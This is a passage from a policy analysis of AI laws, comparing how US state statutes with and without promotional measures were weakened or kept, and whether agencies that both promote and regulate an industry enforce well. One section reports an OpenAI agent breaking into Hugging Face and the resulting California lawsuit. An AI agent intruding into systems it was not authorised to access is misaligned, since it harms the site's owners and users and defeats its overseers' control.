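| Clean-energy credits | Senate 51–50, House 220–207 | Many ended or shortened |
| Chip subsidies | Senate 64–33, House 243–187 | Grants kept, tax credit increased |

The subsidies survived with some changes. In August 2025, the administration turned Intel's unpaid grants into part of a government stake in the company. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies* counts the CHIPS Act among the Biden-era laws that proved less durable than their designers had hoped. That seems too harsh on the factory subsidies, which survived 2025 much more intact than the energy credits.

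The original votes on the two laws fit the finding that laws with more opposition are more likely to change. No Republican had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, while 17 Republican senators and 24 House Republicans had voted for the CHIPS Act. Some Republicans also saw chip factories as a matter of national security. The CHIPS money, including an estimated $8.5 billion for Intel, went to a few large companies that knew exactly where it came from and had accepted conditions in return. Much of it was under contract by the time Trump took office. The Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits had no fixed limit on their cost, so cutting them offered Republican leaders more savings to offset their tax cuts.

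Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. They do suggest that sending money to the other party's districts isn't enough to protect a law, since the energy credits did that on a large scale. Unlike the energy credits, crop support and chip subsidies had the backing of a substantial group in the new majority that wanted the policy for its own reasons.

The promotional half of a combined AI law is more likely than the risk rule to have that kind of support, because both parties tend to like training and computing. The risk rule needs its own supporters in both parties, and a large vote for the package is weak evidence that it has them. For example, food aid was part of a bill that won 369 House votes in 2018, but a House majority voted to cut food aid in 2025.

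## State AI laws with and without promotional parts

State AI laws are too new to measure how many last ten years, since the oldest of the six compared here date from 2024. But legislatures have already delayed, narrowed or replaced some of them. Three of the six include promotional measures.

### California's computing cluster

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute in two AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Since both bills included CalCompute, it can't explain why only one became law, though it could have helped each of them a little.

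The CalCompute provisions in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have taken effect only if a later budget funded them. SB 53 has nearly the same condition, so the promotional part was equally uncertain in both bills.

The duties changed much more between SB 1047 and SB 53. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists safety protocols, annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board. The auditors had to be independent third parties, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. SB 53 keeps the safety protocols and incident reports but gives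 developers 15 days to report most incidents. It drops the audits, the board, the shutdown requirement and the ban on release.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low minimum standard because each company writes its own safety plan and mainly has to be honest about following it.

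AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) records an early version of the bill with only the CalCompute cluster and protections for employees who report dangers. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener expanded it, according to Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for an Assembly committee. Wiener added the main risk rules, which cover safety plans and incident reports, over the summer. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the cluster attracted support, because senators had little reason to oppose a plan with no money attached.

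Newsom's position had also changed. After the veto, he asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to recommend an approach. Their 2025 report favored transparency. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents SB 53 as a response to that report and cites the federal government's failure to act. Industry opposition had softened too. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

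Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models rather than considering how people used them. Yet he signed SB 53, which still selects models by computing power and developers by revenue. SB 53's lighter duties, and the fact that they came from his own experts, seem to have mattered more to him than his objection to size thresholds. CalCompute also let him include an "Innovation" entry in a list of what the law does, where every other entry was a form of oversight or disclosure.

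### Which half California paid for

SB 53 creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members to plan a cluster rather than build one. The consortium must send its plan to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and then disband. Its work depends on an appropriation. In the spring of 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that nobody had been appointed because the legislature had provided no money.

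The budget that followed paid for enforcement. In April, California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) included a request from the Department of Technology for staff to carry out SB 53, but no request for CalCompute. The final agreement, in the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), gives the Department of Justice $2.2 million and eight positions for SB 53, then $2.1 million a year. The Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the law's definitions, gets one manager and $360,000 for temporary help. The items for the Government Operations Agency, which the consortium belongs to, do not mention CalCompute.

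Some work has started anyway. On December 1, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported that a CalCompute consortium was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs, two subjects that SB 53 requires the plan to cover. Its funding may have come from another part of the budget or from outside the state government. The assessment is a step toward a plan, but the legislature would still have to decide whether to pay for a cluster.

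California funded the enforcement staff while the promotional half remained mostly a promise, roughly the opposite of what the suspicious view of combined laws predicts. But combining the two probably didn't cause this, because the same budget also gives the Department of Justice $1.2 million a year to enforce the California AI Transparency Act, a separate law that doesn't include a computing cluster.

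The coalition's behavior fits the earlier evidence on policy feedback better. CalCompute has created a small group of defenders, who have been promoting CalCompute itself by nominating people for the consortium and lobbying for the appropriation.

### A lawsuit that may not need SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

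California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) links the suit to the Hugging Face break-in. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety.

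Bonta could bring such claims under older laws, so the suit is better evidence of his willingness to act than of SB 53's strength. The break-in may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents generally have to involve harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 could still apply if OpenAI had violated its published safety plan or made false statements about following it.

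### New York and Illinois: duties without subsidies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no promotional measures, and both chambers passed it by large margins in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it, which they did in early 2026. The amendments brought most of the duties close to California's, removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups the amended act with California's law as mainly about assessing and disclosing risks.

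So Hochul demanded weaker duties, not a subsidy. She and the legislature also added an office that helps with enforcement. It sits in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and large frontier developers pay its costs. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1 percent of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large." Legislators still have to authorize the spending, but cutting it would save taxpayers almost nothing, so they have less reason to cut this office than one that competes with schools for money.

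New York funded public computing through its budget. In 2024, the state launched Empire AI, a computing consortium with universities, and researchers were using its first machines before the RAISE Act passed. Empire AI, like Connecticut's AI academy, got its funding without an AI safety bill. California included its public computing cluster in a safety law and has not yet built it.

Illinois imposes stricter duties than California or New York. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Those with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent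 auditor every year to check their compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists no grants, computing resources or regulatory sandbox. Capitol News Illinois reported that the House still passed the bill unanimously. Sponsors had modeled it on the California and New York laws. The largest developers already had to write safety plans for California, so most of the extra cost in Illinois would come from the bill's audits. The Center Square, a news service, reported broad support from industry leaders.

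These two laws show that frontier duties can pass without promotional measures. They are weaker evidence on whether promotion would help a more difficult bill. The duties fall on a small number of very large companies, most of them based in other states, and a sponsor who faces no serious opposition has no reason to offer a training fund. The Illinois audits will at least create paid work for auditors, who might defend the law later.

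### How Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, applied to many more businesses. It covered AI that helped make important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers also needed a risk-management program and regular impact assessments to check whether a system might discriminate. Deployers had to tell people about the AI, explain unfavorable decisions to those affected and offer them an appeal. The law contained no subsidies for AI.

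Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a rewrite in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August, when they moved the start date to June 30, 2026. Businesses continued to object to the law's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

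Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer.

The replacement passed quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1 and passed it 34 to 1 on May 7. The House passed it 57 to 6 with changes, which the Senate approved on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement. He called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

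Legislators kept most of the duties that begin when a company uses AI on someone, but removed most of those meant to prevent discrimination beforehand, including the reasonable-care duty, risk-management programs and impact assessments. A rejected job applicant will still get a notice, an explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct wrong data and a right to ask for human review. But the employer no longer has to check in advance whether its software treats one group worse than another. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new act sets rules for how courts divide fault between the developer and the company using the system.

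A few provisions are stricter. Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years. The act also voids contract clauses that would shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory use of AI to another company (Holland & Knight, 2026). But until 2030, the Attorney General must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing. The duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

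### Would subsidies have saved the 2024 law?

Suppose the 2024 law had given a Colorado maker of hiring software a grant of $100,000 a year, and complying with the law's duties cost the company $60,000 a year. The company would have gained $40,000 a year from the law, so it would have fought a full repeal. But a legislature can rewrite the duties and leave the grant alone, as Colorado could have done in 2026. The company would then save up to $60,000 a year by supporting the rewrite, regardless of the size of the grant.

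Most industry beneficiaries would therefore probably have helped replace the law, and the grants might have given them better access to the legislators doing it. Organized industries already seem to have been good at protecting themselves, since Holland & Knight lists new accommodations in the final text for health care organizations, insurers, creditors, educational institutions and regulated medical devices.

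Auditors and companies that had already paid to comply were the most likely to defend the duties. But the 2024 law let companies do their own impact assessments, so it guaranteed no work for outside auditors, and the delay gave everyone a reason to postpone spending. The law also never took effect, so no applicant had received an explanation or won an appeal under it, and the people it was meant to protect had no concrete benefit to lose.

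### Sandboxes in Texas and Utah

Texas started with a bill much like Colorado's. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 in December 2024, with a regulatory sandbox and duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Facing strong opposition from business groups, he replaced it three months later with HB 149, which kept the sandbox and dropped most of the duties on private companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025. As with CalCompute, the promotional measure was in both versions, so it can't explain why only the second became law.

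HB 149 mainly bans building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. A biased hiring program would violate it only if the state could prove that somebody intended the discrimination. The Attorney General must give companies 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

The sandbox lets approved companies test products for up to 36 months without some of the licenses or approvals that state law would otherwise require. It cannot waive HB 149's own bans, so the relief weakens other Texas laws rather than the AI duties in the same statute. Those duties require so little of most companies that few would need relief from them.

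Utah's SB 149, from March 2024, combined disclosure duties with the creation of an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Companies had to tell customers they were dealing with generative AI if the customers asked, and licensed professionals such as therapists had to say so without being asked. The office runs a "learning laboratory" and can sign agreements that temporarily relax state rules for a company testing a product.

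In 2025, Utah's legislature narrowed the disclosure duties so that they apply mostly when a customer clearly asks or a conversation is high-risk, and it postponed the act's expiry from 2025 to 2027. It also passed new rules for mental health chatbots, which the promotional office had chosen as the subject of its first study. The office may therefore have helped produce a new risk rule as well as relief from existing ones.

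Reliable figures on participation and enforcement are scarce in Utah and Texas. By early 2026, Utah had announced only a handful of agreements, including one with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, and one with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. A few startups are unlikely to form a strong lobby for the rest of the act. Texas law requires annual reports on its sandbox, which should eventually provide a better count of participants.

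These states still have power over AI companies despite their weak AI statutes. In September 2024, before HB 149 existed, Texas used its general consumer protection law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a health care AI company, over the company's claims about accuracy.

### Six laws side by side

| Law | Promotional measures | Main duties | Enacted | First amendment or delay | Direction | Enforcer | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
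|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Plan for a public computing cluster | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports | September 2025 | None known | – | Attorney General | One suit against OpenAI, not clearly under SB 53 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Safety plans, incident reports | December 2025 | Early 2026 | Mostly weaker, but adds an office | Attorney General, with the new office | Duties start January 2027 |
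| Illinois SB 315 | None | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits | July 2026 | None known | – | Attorney General | Duties start January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | None | Reasonable care, risk programs, impact assessments, notices | May 2024 | August 2025 delay; replaced May 2026 | Weaker | Attorney General | None; never took effect |
| Texas HB 149 | Sandbox | Bans on some intentional harms | June 2025 | None known | – | Attorney General | No reliable count |
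| Utah SB 149 | Sandbox | Telling customers about AI | March 2024 | 2025 | Narrower, but lasts longer | Division of Consumer Protection | No reliable count |

Legislators weakened two of the three laws without promotional measures (New York's and Colorado's) and one of the three with them (Utah's). This slightly favors the idea that promotion protects risk rules, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If three of the six laws were picked at random, at least two of them would be laws without promotional measures half the time (10 of 20 possible combinations). Even a result in which legislators weakened all three laws without promotional measures and none of the others would occur by chance one time in 20.

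The count also depends on how one treats the cuts to New York's law. Hochul obtained them as a condition of signing, so one could reasonably treat them as part of enactment, which would leave each group with one weakened law.

A simpler explanation, that rules burdening many ordinary businesses are hard to keep, fits the table at least as well. Colorado's law covered employers, lenders and landlords across the state, and it was cut back the most. The frontier laws affect only a few giant companies, and the Texas and Utah laws require little of anyone. To separate this effect from that of promotion, researchers would need a law with broad, demanding duties and a large subsidy that reached people. None of these six qualifies, since the promotional measures are an unbuilt cluster and two small sandboxes.

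Repeated attempts within one state are more informative. Wiener kept CalCompute and Capriglione kept his sandbox, but both cut the duties. Maroney kept the AI academy in all three of his Connecticut bills while the duties on businesses shrank. In each state, the governor signed only after the sponsor had reduced what companies had to do, which is fairly good evidence that smaller duties helped these bills pass. This evidence can't show that the promotional measures were useless, because none of the three sponsors tried the smaller duties without them.

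## Agencies that both promote and regulate an industry

In five of the six states just compared, the attorney general enforces the AI law and has no duty to help AI companies grow. The Great American AI Act draft would have made one Commerce Department office responsible for both overseeing safety audits and speeding up the adoption of AI. South Korea has given its science ministry a similar pair of jobs.

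Agencies that both promote and regulate an industry have a bad reputation. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, describes how critics blamed regulators' other duties after the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Governments reorganized the regulators each time. There are good reasons to think a second mission weakens enforcement, but the evidence is more mixed than those reactions suggest.

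### How a second job can crowd out the first

An office that promotes AI can point to a new data center or a thousand trained workers, but nobody can count the accidents that a safety office prevents. If Congress rewards what it can count, the director of an agency with both jobs has a reason to move staff from safety to promotion. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that this can happen even if the industry has no improper influence and the agency's staff want exactly what Congress wants.

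Biber draws on a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks. In their model, it matters how accurately the employer can measure each task and whether doing more of one makes the others easier or harder.

A small version shows why. Suppose an agency chooses an amount of promotion, p, and an amount of safety work, s. It earns 1 for each unit its overseers see, in the form of bigger budgets, say, or fewer hostile hearings. They see all of the promotion but only 30 percent of the safety work, so a unit of safety work really earns 0.3. If the same people do both jobs, the cost depends on their total effort, and the agency maximizes

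p + 0.3s − (p + s)²/2.

An extra unit of effort on either job costs the agency p + s, its total effort on promotion (p) and safety (s), but earns it 1 in promotion and only 0.3 in safety. The agency therefore works only on promotion, until the cost of an extra unit reaches 1, at p = 1 and s = 0. To get any safety work, overseers would have to raise the reward for each unit of it they see to at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Above that level, the agency would drop promotion completely.

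If each job has its own staff and budget, the cost is p²/2 + s²/2 instead. The agency then chooses p = 1 and s = 0.3, and promotion doesn't reduce safety work. But separating the jobs solves only part of the problem, because overseers would get s = 1 if they could see all the safety work.

Most agencies fall somewhere in between. Adding a term kps to the separate costs covers the whole range, where k measures how much the jobs get in each other's way:

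| Relationship between the jobs | k | Promotion | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share all their staff time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| They compete a little | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| They are independent | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Each makes the other easier | −0.2 | 1.10 | 0.52 |

Safety work falls to zero once k reaches 0.3, a moderate level of competition between promotion and regulation. But if the two jobs help each other, a combined agency does more safety work than a separate one would. Much of the argument about dual mandates is about whether the jobs compete (positive k) or help each other (negative k).

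The visible job in the model need not be promotion. A state attorney general with a backlog of consumer fraud cases, which voters notice, has the same reason to neglect AI audits. Giving enforcement to an office that doesn't promote AI therefore doesn't guarantee that the office will enforce the rules.

Promoting an industry can also change how officials see the companies they regulate. An office that needs developers to join its programs may come to think of them as something like clients and hesitate to fine them.

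Opponents of a rule may even want its enforcer to have these problems. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's supporters usually need votes from its opponents, who use that leverage to weaken its design. Reading notes on adambrown.info quote him warning that opponents keep looking for structures that "will inhibit the agency's performance." In one of his cases, the federal workplace safety agency created in 1970, Congress put the agency's research institute in a different department and gave appeals to a separate commission. This suggests that opponents can weaken an agency by dividing its work as well as by adding to it.

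A promotional duty would suit such opponents well. Few legislators want to vote against economic growth, and the duty gives a future director a lawful reason to be lenient with companies. A sponsor who adds one to win votes may weaken enforcement.

### Do agencies with several missions perform worse?

Carrigan compared 144 federal agencies using scores from the White House budget office, which rated more than 1,000 programs between 2002 and 2008 on how well they met their goals. The 38 agencies that had both regulatory and other programs averaged 47.9 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for the rest. The gap remained, at about 9.5 points, when he adjusted for funding and political leaning, and when he compared agencies within the same department.

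That result supports the critics, but another of his does not. In the mixed agencies, regulatory programs scored 49.0 and other programs 48.2. If other missions had simply taken effort away from regulation, their programs should have scored much higher than the regulatory ones.

The test isn't perfect. The scores came from overseers, so they may miss neglect that overseers can't see. Many of the other programs, which included research and grants of all kinds, didn't promote the industry the agency regulated. Congress may also give several missions to agencies whose work would be difficult anyway.

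Confusion among staff seems to be part of the explanation. In surveys, about 29 percent of employees in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent in other agencies. But even after Carrigan took this into account, mixed agencies scored more than 15 percent lower.

His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), attributes much of the trouble to agencies having to support and restrain the same target. An AI office that recruits a developer to a program and also reviews that developer's audits has this problem. An office that trains nurses to use AI and reviews developers' audits mostly avoids it, although the two tasks may still compete for money.

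### The Minerals Management Service

The best-known American example is the Minerals Management Service, which Interior Secretary James Watt created in 1982 to lease offshore tracts to oil companies, regulate their drilling and collect the government's share of the revenue. It had about 1,600 staff, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil. The national commission that investigated found that the agency had always had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" and that it lacked money and technical expertise, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

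Carrigan found little sign that collecting oil revenue had made the agency reluctant to restrict drilling, as many critics thought it had. The revenue group worked from Colorado, with its own computer systems. An agency that was sacrificing safety to collect revenue should also have been better at collecting it, but the revenue group was the part of the agency that Congress complained about. From 1986 to 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue and seven mainly about offshore energy.

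However, the two groups competed for money. Over the 15 years to 1997, the offshore group's budget fell by 38 percent after inflation, and the part for regulation fell by 24 percent. The revenue group grew from 466 to 691 staff. Its budget rose faster than the offshore group's in years when a House oversight committee questioned the agency about revenue.

The two-task model would partly predict this, because uncollected royalties are easy to count and the risk of a blowout isn't. Offshore spills were at historically low levels until 2010, so Congress had little reason to think that safety needed more money. But in the model, the agency moves its own effort toward the job that earns it the most, whereas here Congress moved the resources because royalty collection, the more visible job, was going badly.

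The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss, because the same group handled both. Even so, Carrigan argues that politics explains much of the agency's behavior. From the mid-1990s, the agency faced broad political and public pressure for more domestic oil, and a separate safety regulator would have faced it too.

A different structure also would not have changed where inspectors came from. An employee at one Louisiana office told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that they had grown up in the same towns. Staff at the office accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies.

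### What improved after the breakups

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and by the early 1970s it had faced years of complaints that its regulation was too weak. In 1974, Congress divided the agency, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a separate research agency.

This removed the formal conflict, but any gain in safety is harder to identify. In 1979, four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the regulator, which had inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff, had kept some of the old promotional attitude. Much of the later tightening, including better operator training and emergency planning, followed the accident rather than the reorganization. Those changes may have been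 easier because the regulator had no reactor program to defend, but there is no good way to test that.

Lawmakers can also bring promotion back into a regulator's mission without merging agencies. In 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

The Interior Department began breaking up the Minerals Management Service a month after the 2010 explosion. It moved revenue collection to a separate office that October and a year later divided leasing and safety between two bureaus. William Reilly, the national commission's co-chair, supported the change but thought it was "not enough", according to KUNC (2011). He wanted a safety director with a fixed term, who would be less exposed to political pressure.

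The rules did become stricter. The Interior Department's 2026 order on offshore agencies, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, lists stronger standards for controlling wells and preventing blowouts, mandatory safety management systems and independent checks. But the spill gave the department a strong reason to adopt these rules, and it could have done so without dividing the agency.

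Enforcement improved more slowly. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), the new safety bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the spill. GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government operations in February 2017. It also found that the bureau had halted a trial of risk-based inspections in 2016, after headquarters made poor use of advice from experienced regional staff. A later outside review, reported by Petroleum News, supported keeping the bureau independent and found that it had met four of GAO's recommendations. The problems GAO described look like ordinary bad management, and they persisted after the bureau was freed from other missions.

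On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order ending the separation by combining the leasing and safety bureaus, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. In its April announcement, *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), the department had promised to keep all existing protections. It justifies the merger by citing duplicated management and the burden of coordination, and expects it to help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

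The department is keeping revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. If Carrigan is right, separating leasing from safety matters more, because one group had handled both.

The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. The national commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless." Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, thought safety could still be a focus if the department designed the new agency properly. If enforcement declines, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the staff cuts caused it.

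The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission has also lasted longer than the one at Interior. Congress divided the commission by statute, and the nuclear regulator is still separate after half a century. Merging it with a promotional agency again would take another statute. An Interior secretary separated leasing from safety by order, and a successor reversed the change less than 15 years later.

### The case for one agency

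The Interior Department's complaint about coordination has some historical support. Carrigan describes how the two agencies that shared responsibility for offshore oil before 1982 duplicated some work and overlooked other work. Watt's new agency was partly meant to fix this, but its revenue and offshore groups were so separate that the offshore group failed to pass on production figures the revenue group needed to check companies' payments. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan likewise warns that separating missions can cause coordination failures.

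Expertise is another reason to combine jobs. In 2010, Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke argued that the central bank's knowledge made it uniquely qualified to supervise large banks. Congress left that role with the Federal Reserve but gave consumer protection to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau had a clearer mission but little industry support, and in 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum it could draw from the Federal Reserve. An agency that also helps companies may find it easier to defend its budget.

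Someone also has to decide how much risk to accept in return for a new drug, oil well or AI model. A single agency can settle this internally, while two may disagree until the White House or a court steps in. But an agency that decides internally can put promotion ahead of safety without anyone outside noticing.

Biber describes a middle course, in which the agency with several goals still makes the decisions but a second agency monitors it. DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, proposed that the second agency lobby for the neglected goal. In hydropower, for example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses dams, and fish and wildlife agencies recommend conditions. Their recommendations can be extensive. Moore, Maclin and Kershner (2001), in *Testing theories of agency behavior*, analyzed 933 recommendations for 72 projects, or about 13 per project.

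In a stronger version, the second agency can block a decision. The Fish and Wildlife Service has something close to this power when a federal project might drive an endangered species to extinction. Biber expects stronger powers to protect the neglected goal better, but they also bring more litigation and delay.

In the two-task model, an outside agency would help by making more of the safety work visible. If overseers saw 60 percent of that work instead of 30 percent, safety work would rise from 0.10 to 0.42 when safety and promotion compete a little. When the two jobs share all their staff time, safety work would stay at zero because promotion would still be better rewarded. Outside scrutiny therefore works best when the safety staff already have some time and money of their own.

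### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government's main office for testing advanced AI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as the industry's primary contact in government for testing and research. The Center was set up to test models under voluntary agreements, without power to fine developers. Promoting the industry could therefore affect what it tests and how frankly it reports the results, but would have little enforcement to weaken. The Center has good reason to treat companies as clients because it depends on their cooperation for access to their models.

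The Center is also small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year for the Center and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" but withdrew his proposals to provide $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of specialist technical experts the Center could hire. With so little money and a limit on experts, time spent promoting adoption is likely to reduce the time available for testing.

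His earlier package with Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act draft, would have authorized the full $100 million and removed a limit of 15 on expert appointments at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Center's parent agency. But section 102 of the draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives would have given the Center a broad set of purposes with no order of priority, including accelerating "the secure innovation and adoption" of AI and measuring and mitigating national security risks. Congress sometimes does rank an agency's purposes. Biber notes, for example, that the National Park Service has to provide for visitors only in ways that leave the parks unimpaired.

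The section then lists 27 duties, the 24th of which is overseeing the private auditors of frontier developers. Others include identifying techniques to promote AI development, listing occupations that need AI training and studying how AI could help the government fight fraud. The order of the duties has no legal force, but with so many of them, a director might have few staff to assign to each.

Many of these duties would complement each other. For example, an expert who tests whether a model can assist a cyberattack also learns how to write better security advice for companies that want to use the model. The audits create a sharper conflict, because the Center could refer a developer to the Attorney General after a bad audit, which might slow the adoption that the Center was supposed to accelerate. The Center would be supporting and restraining the same company, which is the kind of conflict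 Carrigan found most damaging.

A confidentiality clause could have made enforcement harder still. If a company gave the Center information under the Center's listed duties, the clause would have barred any federal, state, local or tribal government from using it to regulate the activity concerned. The clause covered private entities able to "develop or evaluate" advanced AI, which could include the auditors, so a developer's lawyers might have argued that the government couldn't use the audit against their client. The sponsors presumably didn't mean to protect bad audit results, since the draft also provided for referrals to the Attorney General.

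Moe's theory is one explanation for a clause like this, and for the draft's provision ending the Center's legal authority after three years. An innocent explanation for the clause is that companies may share more about their models if regulators can't use the information against them. That makes sense for voluntary testing but much less for mandatory audits, and the draft put both in the same office.

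Under the draft, the Center would have published summaries of the auditors' findings, which would have made safety work more visible. It could also have charged fees to auditors and large developers and spent the money without waiting for an appropriation. But the draft let the Center spend the fees on any of its 27 duties, so money collected to oversee audits could have gone to promotion.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid this conflict inside the Center by moving the audits to a new Under Secretary. But both offices would still answer to the Commerce Secretary, whose department exists largely to help American business. The Under Secretary would also have no set budget. If the new office had to borrow experts from the Center, the same people would again be divided between the two jobs.

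## AI laws in South Korea, Japan and the European Union

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) both helps the AI industry grow and enforces the duties on it, jobs that the FRONTIER Act would divide between two offices. Both jobs come from one statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. By contrast, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is nearly all promotion, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is mostly risk rules.

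### Nineteen bills in one law

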